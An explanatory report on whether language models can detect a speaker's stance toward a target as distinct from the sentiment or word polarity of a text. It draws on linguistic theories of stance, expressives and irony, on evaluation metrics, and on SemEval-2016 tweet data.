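# Can language models tell a speaker's stance toward a target from the meaning of the words?

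## Stance, sentiment and word meaning

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author is for, against or neutral toward a target, which may be a person, a group, a thing or a claim. It is closely related to sentiment analysis, which sorts texts by positive or negative tone. Social scientists have widely used sentiment scores as a stand-in for opinion.

Inferring stance from sentiment is risky because even a very short text can express different stances toward different targets, so a reader must know the target first. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" The words are happy, but the writer is plainly hostile toward Donald Trump and in favor of his departure. The text supports no conclusion about the writer's stance toward an unrelated target, such as legal abortion.

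Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do this labelling from a plain instruction, with no training for the task. A model's correct answer may depend on how the text bears on the target, or only on how pleasant or unpleasant the words are. Both often give the same label. For example, a film review full of praise is nearly always in favour of the film. Only texts where the two give different labels can show which one a model relies on.

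### Four properties of an utterance

Word polarity is how positive or negative a word is by itself. Wilson, Wiebe and Hoffmann, in *Recognizing Contextual Polarity*, call this prior polarity and distinguish it from the polarity of the phrase in which the word appears. Positive words appear in phrases that express negative sentiment, and words with a clear prior polarity quite often express no sentiment in context. For example, "love" is a positive word, but "I would love to see him in prison" expresses a negative stance toward him.

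Sentiment is the overall positive or negative tone of a text, whatever its object. Stance is whether the speaker is for, against or neutral toward a named target. Speaker intent is what the speaker is trying to do by saying something. Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) treat intent detection as a separate task in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding*. The distinction matters because a person can dislike a target without planning to do anything about it.

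| Text | Word polarity | Sentiment | Stance (target) | Speaker intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!" | "excited": positive | positive | against (Trump) | to celebrate |
| "The policy is harsh but necessary" | "harsh": negative | negative | favor (the policy) | to defend the policy |
| "I'm voting for Joe Biden" | no marked words | neutral | favor (voting for Biden) | to declare a vote |
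| "She finishes at six and takes the side door", sent to an accomplice in an assault | no marked words | neutral | against (the woman) | to prepare the assault |

The policy example comes from Song and colleagues. The Biden example comes from Burnham, who points out that the speaker could be an enthusiast or a dejected progressive who sees Biden as the least bad option. Both would have the same stance but different feelings about him. The last row is invented. Its words are not hostile, and the same sentence would be harmless if sent to a colleague who is giving the woman a lift, so both the stance and the intent depend on the situation.

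Stance also differs from what a person privately thinks. Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, found 28 distinct usages of the word across 19 studies in fields from sociolinguistics to philosophy. They propose distinguishing stance, generally a public statement of an evaluation, from attitude, a private evaluation. The two are likely related, but imperfectly, because people flatter and conform. A single message gives a classifier the public evaluation and at best a clue to the private one.

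### The task as a function

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, write the task as a function of two inputs, a target *t* and a text *u*:

ŷ = f(t, u), where ŷ is one of {favor, against, neutral}

*Stance Detection on Social Media* (AlDayel and Magdy, 2020) compares the definitions of sentiment analysis and stance detection. The main difference is that stance detection takes a target as well as the text, while sentiment analysis in its basic form takes only the text. The paper's example "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race" is negative in sentiment but supportive of Hillary Clinton.

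The correct stance label for a text can depend on which target is named. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) discusses a tweet that reads "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" The correct label is favor when the target is "legalization of abortion" and against when it is "pro-life movement". A classifier that never sees the target must return the same label both times, so it can get at most one right. Researchers use such a classifier, called a text-only baseline, to measure how well stance can be predicted from the words alone.

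Stance differs from sentiment even when sentiment is measured toward the target instead of across the whole text. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024), a survey, lists three differences. The text may not mention the target, the opinion in the text may be about something else, and the target may be an event, whereas sentiment analysis usually deals with entities and their aspects. Mohammad and colleagues illustrate the second difference with a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican lineup. The opinion is about Bush, but a reader can infer that the tweet's author is probably against Trump.

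A stance label records the more probable reading of a text. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020) describes a tweet hostile to Mitt Romney whose author is likely to favor Barack Obama, but notes that one can oppose Romney without supporting Obama. Burnham builds probability into his definition through textual entailment, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. He counts a Trump tweet, "It's freezing and snowing in New York – we need global warming!", as entailing the hypothesis that Trump supports global warming. A reader who takes the tweet as a jibe at climate science would reject that inference, so the reliability of such a definition depends on how much readers agree.

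Of the three stance labels, "neutral" has the least precise meaning. Mohammad and colleagues distinguish a speaker who is visibly neutral ("Hillary Clinton has some strengths and some weaknesses") from a text that offers no clue to the speaker's stance. Their annotators found visible neutrality in fewer than 1 percent of cases, so the researchers merged the two options into one label, "neither". *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses "neutral" both for a speaker who takes no side and for a comment irrelevant to the target, and Li and colleagues include ambiguous texts as well. A model's answer of "neutral" therefore does not necessarily attribute a middle position to the speaker.

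Dialogue needs a third input. Suppose somebody writes "I completely agree" in a discussion of a new tax. After "This tax will save lives" the reply is for the tax, and after "This tax is theft" it is against. Ding and colleagues therefore give the classifier the earlier turns and the identity of each speaker. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the label for the *n*th utterance is

ŷₙ = f(t, (sₙ, uₙ), Hₙ)

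where *sₙ* is the current speaker, *uₙ* the current utterance and *Hₙ* the list of all earlier speaker–utterance pairs. The history helps to interpret the last utterance, but the label belongs to that utterance alone.

Some of the necessary context is in neither the text nor the history. Burnham compares two tweets from a widely used dataset that both support the Spanish-language broadcaster Univision. Annotators labelled the first as against Trump and the second as neutral, apparently because only the first tweet's annotators knew that Trump and Univision had quarrelled. In Burnham's own collection of texts about Trump, human coders disagreed on 19.5 percent of those that named him and 34.0 percent of those that did not. A classifier's background knowledge is therefore an unstated input to *f*, and wrong answers can come from gaps in that knowledge as well as from reliance on word polarity.

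### How researchers score the answers

Most of the usual measures start from a grid that sets a classifier's answers against the gold labels, the answers that a dataset treats as correct. Here is an invented classifier on 100 texts:

| | Gold: against | Gold: favor | Gold: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: against | 54 | 10 | 6 | 70 |
| Answer: favor | 6 | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| Answer: neutral | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
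| Total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 54 + 18 + 4 out of 100, or 76 percent. Precision measures how far one can trust a given answer. The classifier answered "favor" 24 times and was right 18 times, a precision of 75 percent. Recall measures how much of a category the classifier found. It found 18 of the 30 texts that were in favor, a recall of 60 percent.

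F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct uses of a label, FP the number of wrong uses and FN the number of texts that should have received the label but did not. For favor this gives 36/54, or 0.67. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, here (0.83 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.67. It is lower than the accuracy because the small neutral category, which the classifier handles badly, counts as much as the large one. A classifier that answered "against" every time would have 60 percent accuracy on these texts but a macro-F1 of 0.25.

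Scores with similar names are not always comparable. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes that some researchers use "macro-F1" for a different quantity, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, and that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mohammad and colleagues average F1 over only the favor and against classes. Under their formula, the same answers from the classifier in the grid would score 0.75 instead of 0.67.

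For systems that look for harmful content, the false positive rate also matters. This is the share of harmless items that a system marks as harmful. A filter that flags 30 of 1,000 harmless messages has a false positive rate of 3 percent. Even at that low rate, if the same batch also held 10 harmful messages and the filter caught them all, 30 of its 40 flags would be false.

Gold labels come from people, and people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two annotators after allowing for luck. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

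κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

with Pₒ the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance; a related measure, Fleiss' kappa, handles more than two annotators. To find Pₑ, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, one multiplies the two annotators' shares for each label and adds up the products. If both use against, favor and neutral for 50, 30 and 20 percent of the texts, Pₑ is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and agreement on 80 percent of texts gives a kappa of 0.68. If both instead answer "against" 90 percent of the time and "favor" the rest, Pₑ rises to 0.82 and the same 80 percent agreement gives a kappa slightly below zero.

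Ding and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 for their Chinese conversations. Mohammad and colleagues report 81.85 percent agreement for their final set of tweets. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the percentage does not correct for chance and Mohammad and colleagues computed it after setting aside the texts on which fewer than 60 percent of annotators agreed.

### What would count as reading stance

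An overseer is a person or automated system that reads conversations to judge whether someone means harm. Some people repeat hateful words to oppose them, while others describe an attack in neutral words. An overseer that judges by word polarity will accuse the first group and miss the second.

A model that mistakes tone for stance can still be highly accurate on ordinary texts, because tone and stance often coincide in them. A better test is to change the target or context so that the stance changes but the words don't, and then to change the wording while keeping the stance the same. A model distinguishes stance from word meaning if its answer changes in the first case but not in the second.

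Both halves have precedents in the testing of language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) distinguishes invariance tests, in which a change to the input should not affect the answer, from directional expectation tests, in which the change should move the answer in a known direction. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) recommends that dataset makers edit their test items by hand, making small changes that keep the original's surface cues but reverse the correct label. For many of the benchmarks in that study, about a person-week of work produced some 1,000 such items, and leading models of the time did much worse on them than on the original tests. For stance, the tester can keep the text unchanged and replace the target or the preceding turn.

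A test needs to vary both the wording and the target, because a model can pass either half alone by using a shortcut. A model that always answers "against" gives the same answer however the text is reworded. A subtler shortcut is to learn which stance negative words indicate for each target, such as "against" for legal abortion and "favor" for the pro-life movement. This shortcut can pass a test that swaps those two targets, but it fails once the wording changes. "I am sad that Hillary lost" and "A Hillary win would have made me so happy" express the same stance in different tones, so a model that relies on tone in this way will get one of them wrong.

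The scoring must also give credit only when a model gets both members of a pair right. Otherwise, when swapping the target changes the stance from favor to against, a text-only baseline can get half of the individual items right, though it can never get a complete pair right. The invariance half is harder to set up because rewording a text often shifts its stance slightly. Someone has to judge that two versions take the same position before a model's inconsistency counts as an error.

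## How speakers convey attitudes their words do not state

A stance classifier takes a finished text and returns a label. Linguists who study conversation instead treat taking a stance as something a person does in front of other people, usually in reply to them. John Du Bois of the University of California, Santa Barbara, presents a well-known version of this view in "The stance triangle", a chapter in Robert Englebretson's collection *Stancetaking in Discourse* (2007). Like Bhattacharya and colleagues, Du Bois uses the word "stance" only for what people express publicly.

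### The stance triangle

Du Bois analyzes a stance as three acts in one: "I evaluate something, and thereby position myself, and thereby align with you." The speaker evaluates an object by attributing some quality or value to it. This positions her, for example as someone who is glad, or who doesn't know. She also aligns herself, to some degree, with or against what another person has said. The two people and the object form the corners of Du Bois's triangle, and the object is what stance detection calls the target.

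In one of Du Bois's recorded conversations, Sam says "I don't like those" and Angela answers "I don't either". Angela leaves out the verb and the object, yet her listeners know what she dislikes. The word "either" marks her stance as a follow-up to Sam's, as "too" would after a positive remark. Neither word has any polarity of its own, but Du Bois observes that English speakers can hardly omit them in such replies.

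Because the sides of the triangle are connected, a listener can work out a missing one from the rest. For example, a listener who knows Sam's evaluation can tell what Angela's is if she agrees with Sam, or can tell that she agrees if she gives the same evaluation.

Now suppose that three neighbors are discussing a new tram line. Ana gives her opinion, Ben replies "Me too", and Carla tells them "You're both wrong". Their probable stances toward the tram line are as follows:

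| Utterance | If Ana said "I love the new tram line" | If Ana said "I hate the new tram line" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's opening line | favor | against |
| "Me too" (Ben) | favor | against |
| "You're both wrong" (Carla) | against | favor |

Ben's "Me too", like "I completely agree" in the discussion of a new tax, expresses only alignment and has no target or evaluation of its own. Carla's "wrong" is negative in both versions, but it applies to her neighbors' opinion, so when they oppose the tram line, the word expresses support for it.

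The earlier turn can be many lines back. In another recording, a girl named Melissa says "I totally agree" 29 lines after her mother told her to take her homework downstairs. Similar words can also have unrelated targets. A trainee air traffic controller says "I'm glad" when his instructor reports no significant problems, and a man on the phone says "I'm so glad" when he hears that a friend and her guest are having fun. Without the preceding lines, a reader would see little difference between the two remarks except the word "so".

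Du Bois treats alignment as a matter of degree. When Ken says he would love to go to Nicaragua, Lenore answers "Yeah" with a falling tone. After a pause, Joanne says "Yeah?" with a rising tone, and then "I want to go too". Du Bois takes her "want" as a weaker commitment than Ken's "love". A classifier with three labels would mark all three speakers as in favor. A transcript without punctuation would also lose the difference between the two yeahs.

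A reader can use the triangle to decide which earlier turn to consult and what to look for there. It is less helpful for recognizing the evaluation itself, which can be difficult when a speaker uses no evaluative words.

### Attitude in words and attitude in facts

Appraisal theory, which the linguists J. R. Martin and P. R. R. White set out in a 2005 book, classifies the ways people express approval and disapproval. Pounds (2015), in *Evaluative Language*, illustrates its three kinds of attitude. Affect is a feeling ("I love tennis"), judgment concerns a person ("she is insincere"), and appreciation concerns a thing ("the concert was a disaster"). A separate part of the theory, engagement, covers how speakers bring in other people's views and endorse or dismiss them, as in "some critics have claimed that". A text can therefore contain an evaluation that its author doesn't share.

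Speakers can also convey an attitude without stating it. A speaker who says "I didn't know what to say" instead of "I felt embarrassed" leaves the listener to infer the feeling. In Pounds's example, a plain fact evokes an attitude: "she hugged her husband" may suggest that the speaker considers the wife a caring person. To infer this, the listener has to assume that hugging one's husband is a sign of care. If the speaker has just mentioned that the wife emptied her husband's bank account that morning, the same words suggest that she is a hypocrite.

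Such premises vary between people and situations. As Pounds notes, "a Victorian property" is praise only to people who value Victorian houses, and "silky hair" counts as praise in an advertisement because advertisements promote things. "Red" is a plain description of a car but often an evaluation of a nose. Taboada (2025), in *Computational evaluation*, makes the same point about "loud", which is usually a complaint about a restaurant but can be praise for a loudspeaker. One reviewer in her collection wrote of a small SUV that "this little truck actually has a lot of leg room… for kids". The statement could be literally true, and recognizing it as criticism depends on knowing that children have short legs.

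Some words that look neutral tend to appear with either welcome or unwelcome things. Studies of large text collections show that "cause" mostly goes with unwelcome things such as pain and distress, and "bring about" with welcome ones such as peace and justice. A system that learns from text can pick up these patterns, which will help it recognize some unstated attitudes. They won't help with the hug or leg room examples, where the attitude comes from the circumstances.

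Evoked attitude is also hard to test. Pounds mentions the view that all language is evaluative to some degree. If so, almost any factual sentence might evoke an attitude in somebody, and two competent readers with different values can then disagree about what attitude it evokes without either misreading it. In 2015, before large language models, Pounds judged that automatic analysis worked reasonably well for explicit evaluation but less well for implicit evaluation that depended heavily on context.

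### Expressive words

Words such as "jerk", "idiot" and "bastard", which linguists call expressives, seem to express an attitude by themselves. A Facebook user asked, "Has anyone ever seen that jerk Trump smile?" The question is about smiling, and answering "no" does not dispute the insult. In an influential analysis, the linguist Christopher Potts treats such insults as side comments that convey how the speaker feels, separate from the main content of the sentence.

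A negative word can also express the attitude of someone other than the speaker. *Literally 'a jerk'* (Domaneschi, Cepollaro and Stojanovic, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Jesse Harris and Potts, in which participants read that a classmate named Sheila had reported her grade from a history professor, followed by the sentence "The jerk always favors long papers." Participants then said who thought the professor was a jerk. When Sheila's grade was very high, 88 percent of answers named the speaker alone. When it was very low, only 54 percent did, while 17 percent named Sheila and 29 percent named both. The word was equally negative in both cases, and readers used the grade to decide whose attitude it expressed.

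Domaneschi and colleagues also asked whether "jerk" reports someone's dislike or describes the target as bad. Both readings are hostile, so their experiments do not show whether the word is always negative, and they do not cover affectionate insults between friends. Suppose that Sofia tells Luca and Claudia that Marco is a jerk, and nobody objects. If she has only reported her dislike, the dislike is hers alone, but if she has described Marco, Luca and Claudia count as accepting her claim about him for the rest of the conversation.

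In the first study, 219 native Italian speakers read short scenes in which somebody calls another person *stronzo*, roughly "a jerk". They rated on a five-point scale how acceptable the remark was. The researchers varied what participants knew beforehand:

- the speaker had a negative attitude toward the person
- the speaker and the listeners had one
- the speaker, the listeners and some other people had one
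- the person must have done something bad
- no relevant information

Participants found the word most acceptable when the person it described must have done something bad, and least acceptable when they had no information. If the word mainly reported dislike, it should have fit best where somebody disliked the person. Whether one person or several felt the dislike made no significant difference.

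In the second study, 112 Italian speakers read the remark without any supporting background and chose the best paraphrase. In 55 percent of the 895 choices, they took the remark to mean that the person must have done something bad, and in 43 percent that the speaker hated the person. In about 2 percent, they chose options in which the listeners shared the hostility. For ordinary negative adjectives such as "unpleasant", the reading about the target was more common, at 64 percent.

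These results fit the idea of a mixed expressive, a word that describes its target and also expresses a feeling. But they are weaker evidence against Potts than they seem. "Luca hates Marco" is a strong paraphrase, since people call others jerks out of mere irritation, and a milder wording might have attracted more votes. Domaneschi and colleagues also raise the possibility that participants in the first study were rating whether the speaker had a good reason for the insult, rather than what the word means. For stance detection, the label is "against" on either reading, but whose stance it is and whether anyone else has accepted it remain open questions.

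### Three accounts of irony

Irony makes even the positive or negative sense of an evaluative word an unreliable guide to the speaker's attitude. Suppose Nora steps out into a storm with a friend and says "What great weather." The classical view, as Giora (1998) describes it in *Irony*, is that irony communicates the opposite of what the speaker says. The philosopher Paul Grice offered an explanation of how a listener works out this opposite meaning.

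Grice held that people in conversation expect one another to follow certain maxims, including the maxim of quality, which is to be truthful. Nora violates this maxim so openly that she must want her friend to notice. He assumes that she still means to tell him something, looks for a related thought that she could sincerely hold, and settles on the opposite of what she said, that the weather is awful. This account is appealing because it explains irony by the same reasoning that people already need to understand hints and understatements.

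Grice's account of irony does badly with irony that is literally true. Forty minutes into a delay, a passenger says "I do love it when trains run on time." She does love it, so she hasn't violated the maxim of quality, and she doesn't mean that she hates punctual trains. Her negative stance is toward the railway company, and changing "love" to "hate" would not reveal it. Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, repeat another objection, that Grice does not explain why it would ever be rational to say the opposite of what one means.

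The anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson based their alternative on the distinction between using a word and mentioning it. A person who says "Rats carry disease" uses the word "rats" to talk about animals, while a person who says "'Rats' has four letters" mentions the word to describe its spelling. In *Irony and the use-mention distinction* (1981), Sperber and Wilson extended this distinction from words to thoughts. On their account, Nora says "What great weather" to echo a thought somebody has had, rather than to describe the weather. She may be echoing a forecaster's promise or her own hope that morning, and she does it to show how foolish the thought now looks.

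The mention theory of irony easily explains the case of the delayed passenger, who echoes the reasonable expectation that trains will run on time. Unlike Grice's account, it also predicts that irony needs something earlier to echo. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, tested this prediction with a reading comprehension task and concluded that the traditional theory was inadequate.

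The echoic theory of irony is harder to apply when a woman says "Thanks ever so much" to a stranger who has let a door slam in her face, because nobody had thanked him or thought he deserved thanks. A defender of the theory can answer that she echoes the thanks a polite stranger would have earned. But the more general the thoughts a speaker can echo, the less the theory rules out. Two of its critics, Seto and Hamamoto, proposed recognizing a kind of irony that echoes nothing, and Sperber and Wilson replied in *Irony and relevance* (1998).

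Use and mention matter well beyond irony. A teacher who writes a slur on the board to explain why it hurts people is mentioning it, and a filter that ignores the distinction will confuse her with someone who shouts it in the street. (Reclaimed slurs are different again, because the people who reclaim them do use the word.)

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig explained irony as pretense. On their account, Nora pretends to be someone silly enough to praise a storm and expects her friend to recognize the pretense. This is a good explanation for the gushing tone that often accompanies such remarks. It also covers long satires told by a foolish narrator, in which the writer echoes no one in particular.

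Pretense is a less natural description when only part of a sentence is ironic. Nora might tell her friend, "The great weather has just taken the roof off the shed." She is sincerely reporting the damage, and someone who really thought the weather was great would not describe it that way. Clark and Gerrig could answer that she is pretending only for the words "great weather", but a pretense that short is difficult to tell apart from an echo.

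All three accounts treat Nora's stance toward the weather as negative, but they differ over whether she has a second target. Grice's analysis doesn't need one. For Sperber and Wilson, she also mocks whoever held the thought she echoes, and for Clark and Gerrig, she mocks the kind of person who would talk like that. If her friend had insisted all week that the weekend would be fine, a listener should probably recognize a stance against his forecast as well as the storm. A dataset that names only the weather as a target will leave out her stance toward the forecast.

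### Irony as inference

None of these accounts gives a number for how confident a listener should be that a remark is ironic. Probability theory can supply one. Suppose that Nora says "What great weather" with probability 0.5 if she is pleased with the weather and 0.1 if she is displeased. The second figure is above zero because displeased people are sometimes ironic. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the prior, which is what the listener believed before she spoke:

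P(displeased | words) = 0.1 × P(displeased) / [0.1 × P(displeased) + 0.5 × P(pleased)]

| Situation | Prior for displeased | Calculation | Posterior for displeased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.98 | 0.098 / (0.098 + 0.010) | 0.91 |
| Gray day | 0.80 | 0.080 / (0.080 + 0.100) | 0.44 |
| Sunshine | 0.10 | 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.450) | 0.02 |

The words are the same in every row, but the listener's conclusion about Nora's stance reverses because the prior changes. A pleased speaker is five times as likely to say these words as a displeased one, so even in the storm they lower the probability of displeasure slightly, from 0.98 to 0.91. With these figures, the ironic reading becomes the more likely one only when the prior probability of displeasure exceeds about 0.83. Somebody who reads Nora's sentence in a forwarded message, without knowing about the weather, has only a general prior and will probably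 take her at her word.

This small example assumes that displeased people sometimes praise the weather but doesn't explain why. Kao and Goodman derive that behavior from a Rational Speech Acts model, in which speaker and listener reason about each other. The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, who believes whatever she hears. The speaker chooses words based on what that listener would learn from them. The real listener then reasons backward from the words to the speaker's situation.

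An important addition is that the speaker may care about only one topic, such as the state of the weather or her own feelings about it, and the real listener doesn't know which. In symbols, the speaker's choice and the listener's inference are

S(u | s, A, q) ∝ exp(λ · U(u | s, A, q))

L(s, A | u) ∝ P(s) · P(A | s) · Σ_q P(q) · S(u | s, A, q)

Here *u* is the utterance, *s* the state of the weather, *A* the speaker's feelings and *q* the topic she wants to address. *U* measures how much the literal listener would learn about *q* from the utterance. It is the logarithm of the probability he would assign to the truth about *q* after hearing *u*. The number λ sets how strongly the speaker prefers informative utterances. The sum runs over every topic she might have had in mind.

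Kao and Goodman found that whether their model recognizes irony depends on how it represents feelings. When feelings were only positive or negative, the model took "The weather is terrible" literally even in beautiful weather. A happy speaker would have had no reason to say it, because it would have told the literal listener nothing true. They then added arousal, the intensity of a feeling. Beautiful and terrible weather both provoke strong feelings, so "terrible" said in sunshine correctly conveys that the speaker feels strongly. The listener already knows from the sunshine that the feeling is probably happy, so the model now favored the ironic reading.

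To compare the model with human judgments, Kao and Goodman first showed 49 participants nine photographs of sunny, cloudy, and rainy or snowy weather. Participants judged how a character such as Ann would rate the weather in each and how she would feel about it. These judgments supplied the model's priors. In another experiment, 59 participants saw the same photographs paired with a remark by Ann containing a randomly chosen adjective, from "terrible" to "amazing", and judged what she really thought and felt. The table shows how closely predictions from several methods correlate with this second set of judgments.

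| Basis of the prediction | State of the weather | Positive or negative feeling | Intensity of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's words, taken literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| The photograph, ignoring her words | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Model without intensity | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Full model | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

In the middle column, which is the closest to stance, ignoring what Ann said predicted people's readings far better than taking her literally, and combining her words with the photograph was better still. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of context, because random pairing put praise next to storms much more often than ordinary conversation does, and Kao and Goodman tuned three of the full model's parameters to the same judgments. Weather is also an easy subject, since nearly everyone agrees on which kind is good. Interpreting a remark about a tax or a politician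 requires a prior about the individual speaker.

Participants also rated how ironic each remark was. "The weather is terrible" averaged 0.90 out of 1 with one of the sunny photographs and 0.15 with one of the bad-weather ones. The high rating is hard to explain under a strict version of Sperber and Wilson's theory, because Ann had no earlier forecast to echo, although asking people about irony may itself make them think of it. Kao and Goodman acknowledge that their model doesn't capture the distinctive features of either echo or pretense. Researchers have since used its central idea, that a listener compares what a speaker said with what she could have said, to train language models.

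### What a reader has to work out

Taboada describes a formal representation of evaluation that she developed with Farah Benamara and Yannick Mathieu. Its four slots are the entity, the aspect of it being evaluated, the sentiment, and the holder of that sentiment. Functions then update the slots to account for negation, sarcasm, world knowledge and other context. In the SUV review, the entity is the vehicle, the aspect is leg room and the holder is the reviewer. The sentiment starts as positive because of "a lot of", and knowledge about children's legs changes it to negative.

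In stance detection, the slots are the attitude's holder, target and direction. Theories of irony and of expressives add the question of whether the speaker endorses the words, and the answer determines which slot needs changing. If Nora is being ironic about the weather, she is still the holder, but the direction reverses. If she is quoting a neighbor who really enjoys storms, the direction stays positive and the neighbor becomes the holder.

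| Text | Who holds the attitude? | Toward what? | Direction | Does the speaker endorse the words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too", after "I hate the new tram line" | the speaker | the tram line | against | yes, including those of the previous speaker |
| "I do love it when trains run on time", during a delay | the speaker | the railway company | against | yes, though not as a description of this train |
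| "The great weather has just taken the roof off the shed" | the speaker | the weather | against | all except "great" |
| "My sister says that jerk next door has complained again" | the sister, the speaker or both | the neighbor | against | unclear |

Every row is labeled "against", and in the first and last rows word polarity alone would produce that label. The sentence about the sister has two plausible holders of the stance. A reader can't tell which is right from the wording alone, but might if they knew how the speaker gets on with the neighbor.

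## How stance datasets reward reading the words alone

Suppose sentiment and stance agree in 80 of the 100 texts in a stance test. A model that uses only sentiment, answering "favor" for positive texts and "against" for negative ones, will get those 80 right and the other 20 wrong. A second model gets 64 of the 80 and 16 of the 20 right. Both models have an accuracy of 80 percent. A tester can see the difference only by scoring the two groups of texts separately. The first model then scores 100 percent on the texts where sentiment and stance agree and 0 percent on the rest, while the second scores 80 percent on both groups.

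Splitting the results this way requires a sentiment label as well as a stance label for every text, and many stance datasets have only stance labels. The best-known dataset with both labels is from 2016.

### Two labels for each tweet

SemEval is a series of competitions in which research groups test their language software on shared data. *SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the first SemEval competition on stance in tweets. The organizers collected tweets ending in hashtags that revealed a stance, such as #HillNo, and then deleted those hashtags. The main part of the competition used 4,163 tweets, each paired with one of five targets: atheism, the claim that climate change is a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. The organizers used the earliest 70 percent for training and the rest for testing.

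At least eight annotators saw each tweet with its target and judged the tweet's stance. They were instructed to choose "favor" even if the tweet only repeated someone else's favorable stance, as in a quotation or retweet, so the labels do not always distinguish the speaker's stance from the quoted person's.

A few months later, at least five annotators per tweet judged sentiment without seeing any target. They answered "What kind of language is the speaker using?" and could choose positive, negative, sarcastic or mocking, mixed, or neither. Mohammad and colleagues then counted sarcasm and mockery as negative. These labels are better than any a program could get by adding up the polarity of words, because the annotators had recognized sarcastic praise.

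Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, give the share of tweets with each combination of labels, in percent:

| Stance | Positive sentiment | Neutral sentiment | Negative sentiment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor | 10.0 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 24.7 |
| Against | 13.8 | 1.5 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Neither | 7.5 | 3.0 | 15.3 | 25.8 |
| Total | 31.3 | 6.4 | 62.3 | 100 |

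People who supported a target wrote negatively more often than positively. By these figures, 40 percent of "favor" tweets are positive. AlDayel and Magdy put the share at about 35 percent, using a version of the dataset with 100 fewer tweets. One of their examples, "The biggest terror threat in the World is climate change", is negative in tone but supports the claim that climate change is a real concern. Another, a cheerful tweet about the fun of having friends who are expecting babies, ends with the hashtag #chooselife and opposes legal abortion.

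Sentiment and stance point the same way in 44 percent of all the tweets and in opposite directions in 27 percent. In the rest, at least one of the two labels is neutral or "neither". A reader who turned positive into "favor", negative into "against" and neutral into "neither" would be right 47 percent of the time. Answering "against" for every tweet would be right slightly more often, at 49 percent.

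Tweets about other subjects show a similar mismatch between tone and stance. Aldayel and Magdy (2019), in *Assessing Sentiment of the Expressed Stance on Social Media*, collected 6,324 replies on antisemitism, gender, immigration and LGBTQ issues, and showed annotators the parent tweet along with each reply. About 54 percent of the supportive replies were negative. On LGBTQ issues, 30 percent of replies were negative but only 7 percent were opposed, so using negative sentiment to measure opposition would have overstated it about fourfold.

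### What perfect sentiment labels achieve

Mohammad and colleagues tested how well the human sentiment labels predicted stance. For each target, they treated positive as favor and negative as against, or the reverse, whichever scored better. The reverse can make sense for a target such as atheism, where most tweets were positive and most opposed the target, presumably because religious people wrote warmly about their faith. In another version, they also used labels for whether the opinion in the tweet was about the target.

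The table compares these methods with others on the test tweets. The pooled score, which is the competition's official one, is the average of the F1 scores for "favor" and "against" over all the tweets together, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows the mean of that average calculated separately for each of the five targets.

| Method | Pooled score | Mean of the five targets |
|---|---|---|
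| Most common label for each target, ignoring the text | 65.2 | 40.1 |
| Human sentiment labels | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Human sentiment labels, plus whether the opinion is about the target | 59.6 | 56.1 |
| Winner of the competition | 67.8 | 56.0 |
| Simple classifier using short sequences of words and letters | 69.0 | 58.0 |

Mohammad and colleagues concluded that sentiment helps to predict stance but is not enough. The right-hand column supports this, since using sentiment scores higher than ignoring the text but still far below 100. A system that always knew the correct sentiment, and whether the opinion was about the target, would have done as well as the best of 19 teams.

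The simple classifier relied little on sentiment to predict stance. When Mohammad and colleagues gave it lists of positive and negative words, its stance score fell from 69.0 to 66.8, although the same lists helped it predict sentiment. It struggled most with tweets that expressed an opinion about something other than the target, which made up about a third of the dataset. A version of it scored 75.0 on tweets about the target and 43.0 on these. A similar classifier for sentiment scored 79 on both groups, so the difficulty was in connecting an opinion about one thing with a stance toward another, not in reading the wording.

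### How the official score flatters a guess

The guesser in the first row of the table uses none of the tweets' text, yet its official score is higher than those of perfect sentiment labels and 14 of the 19 teams. For climate change, it labels all 169 test tweets "favor" and is right on 123. Its F1 on that target is 84 out of 100 for "favor" and zero for "against", an average of 42. On each of the other four targets, it labels every tweet "against", so its F1 for "favor" is zero.

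Pooling the tweets removes these zeros. The climate tweets supply correct "favor" answers and the other targets supply correct "against" answers, so F1 becomes 0.52 for "favor" and 0.78 for "against", with an average of 0.652.

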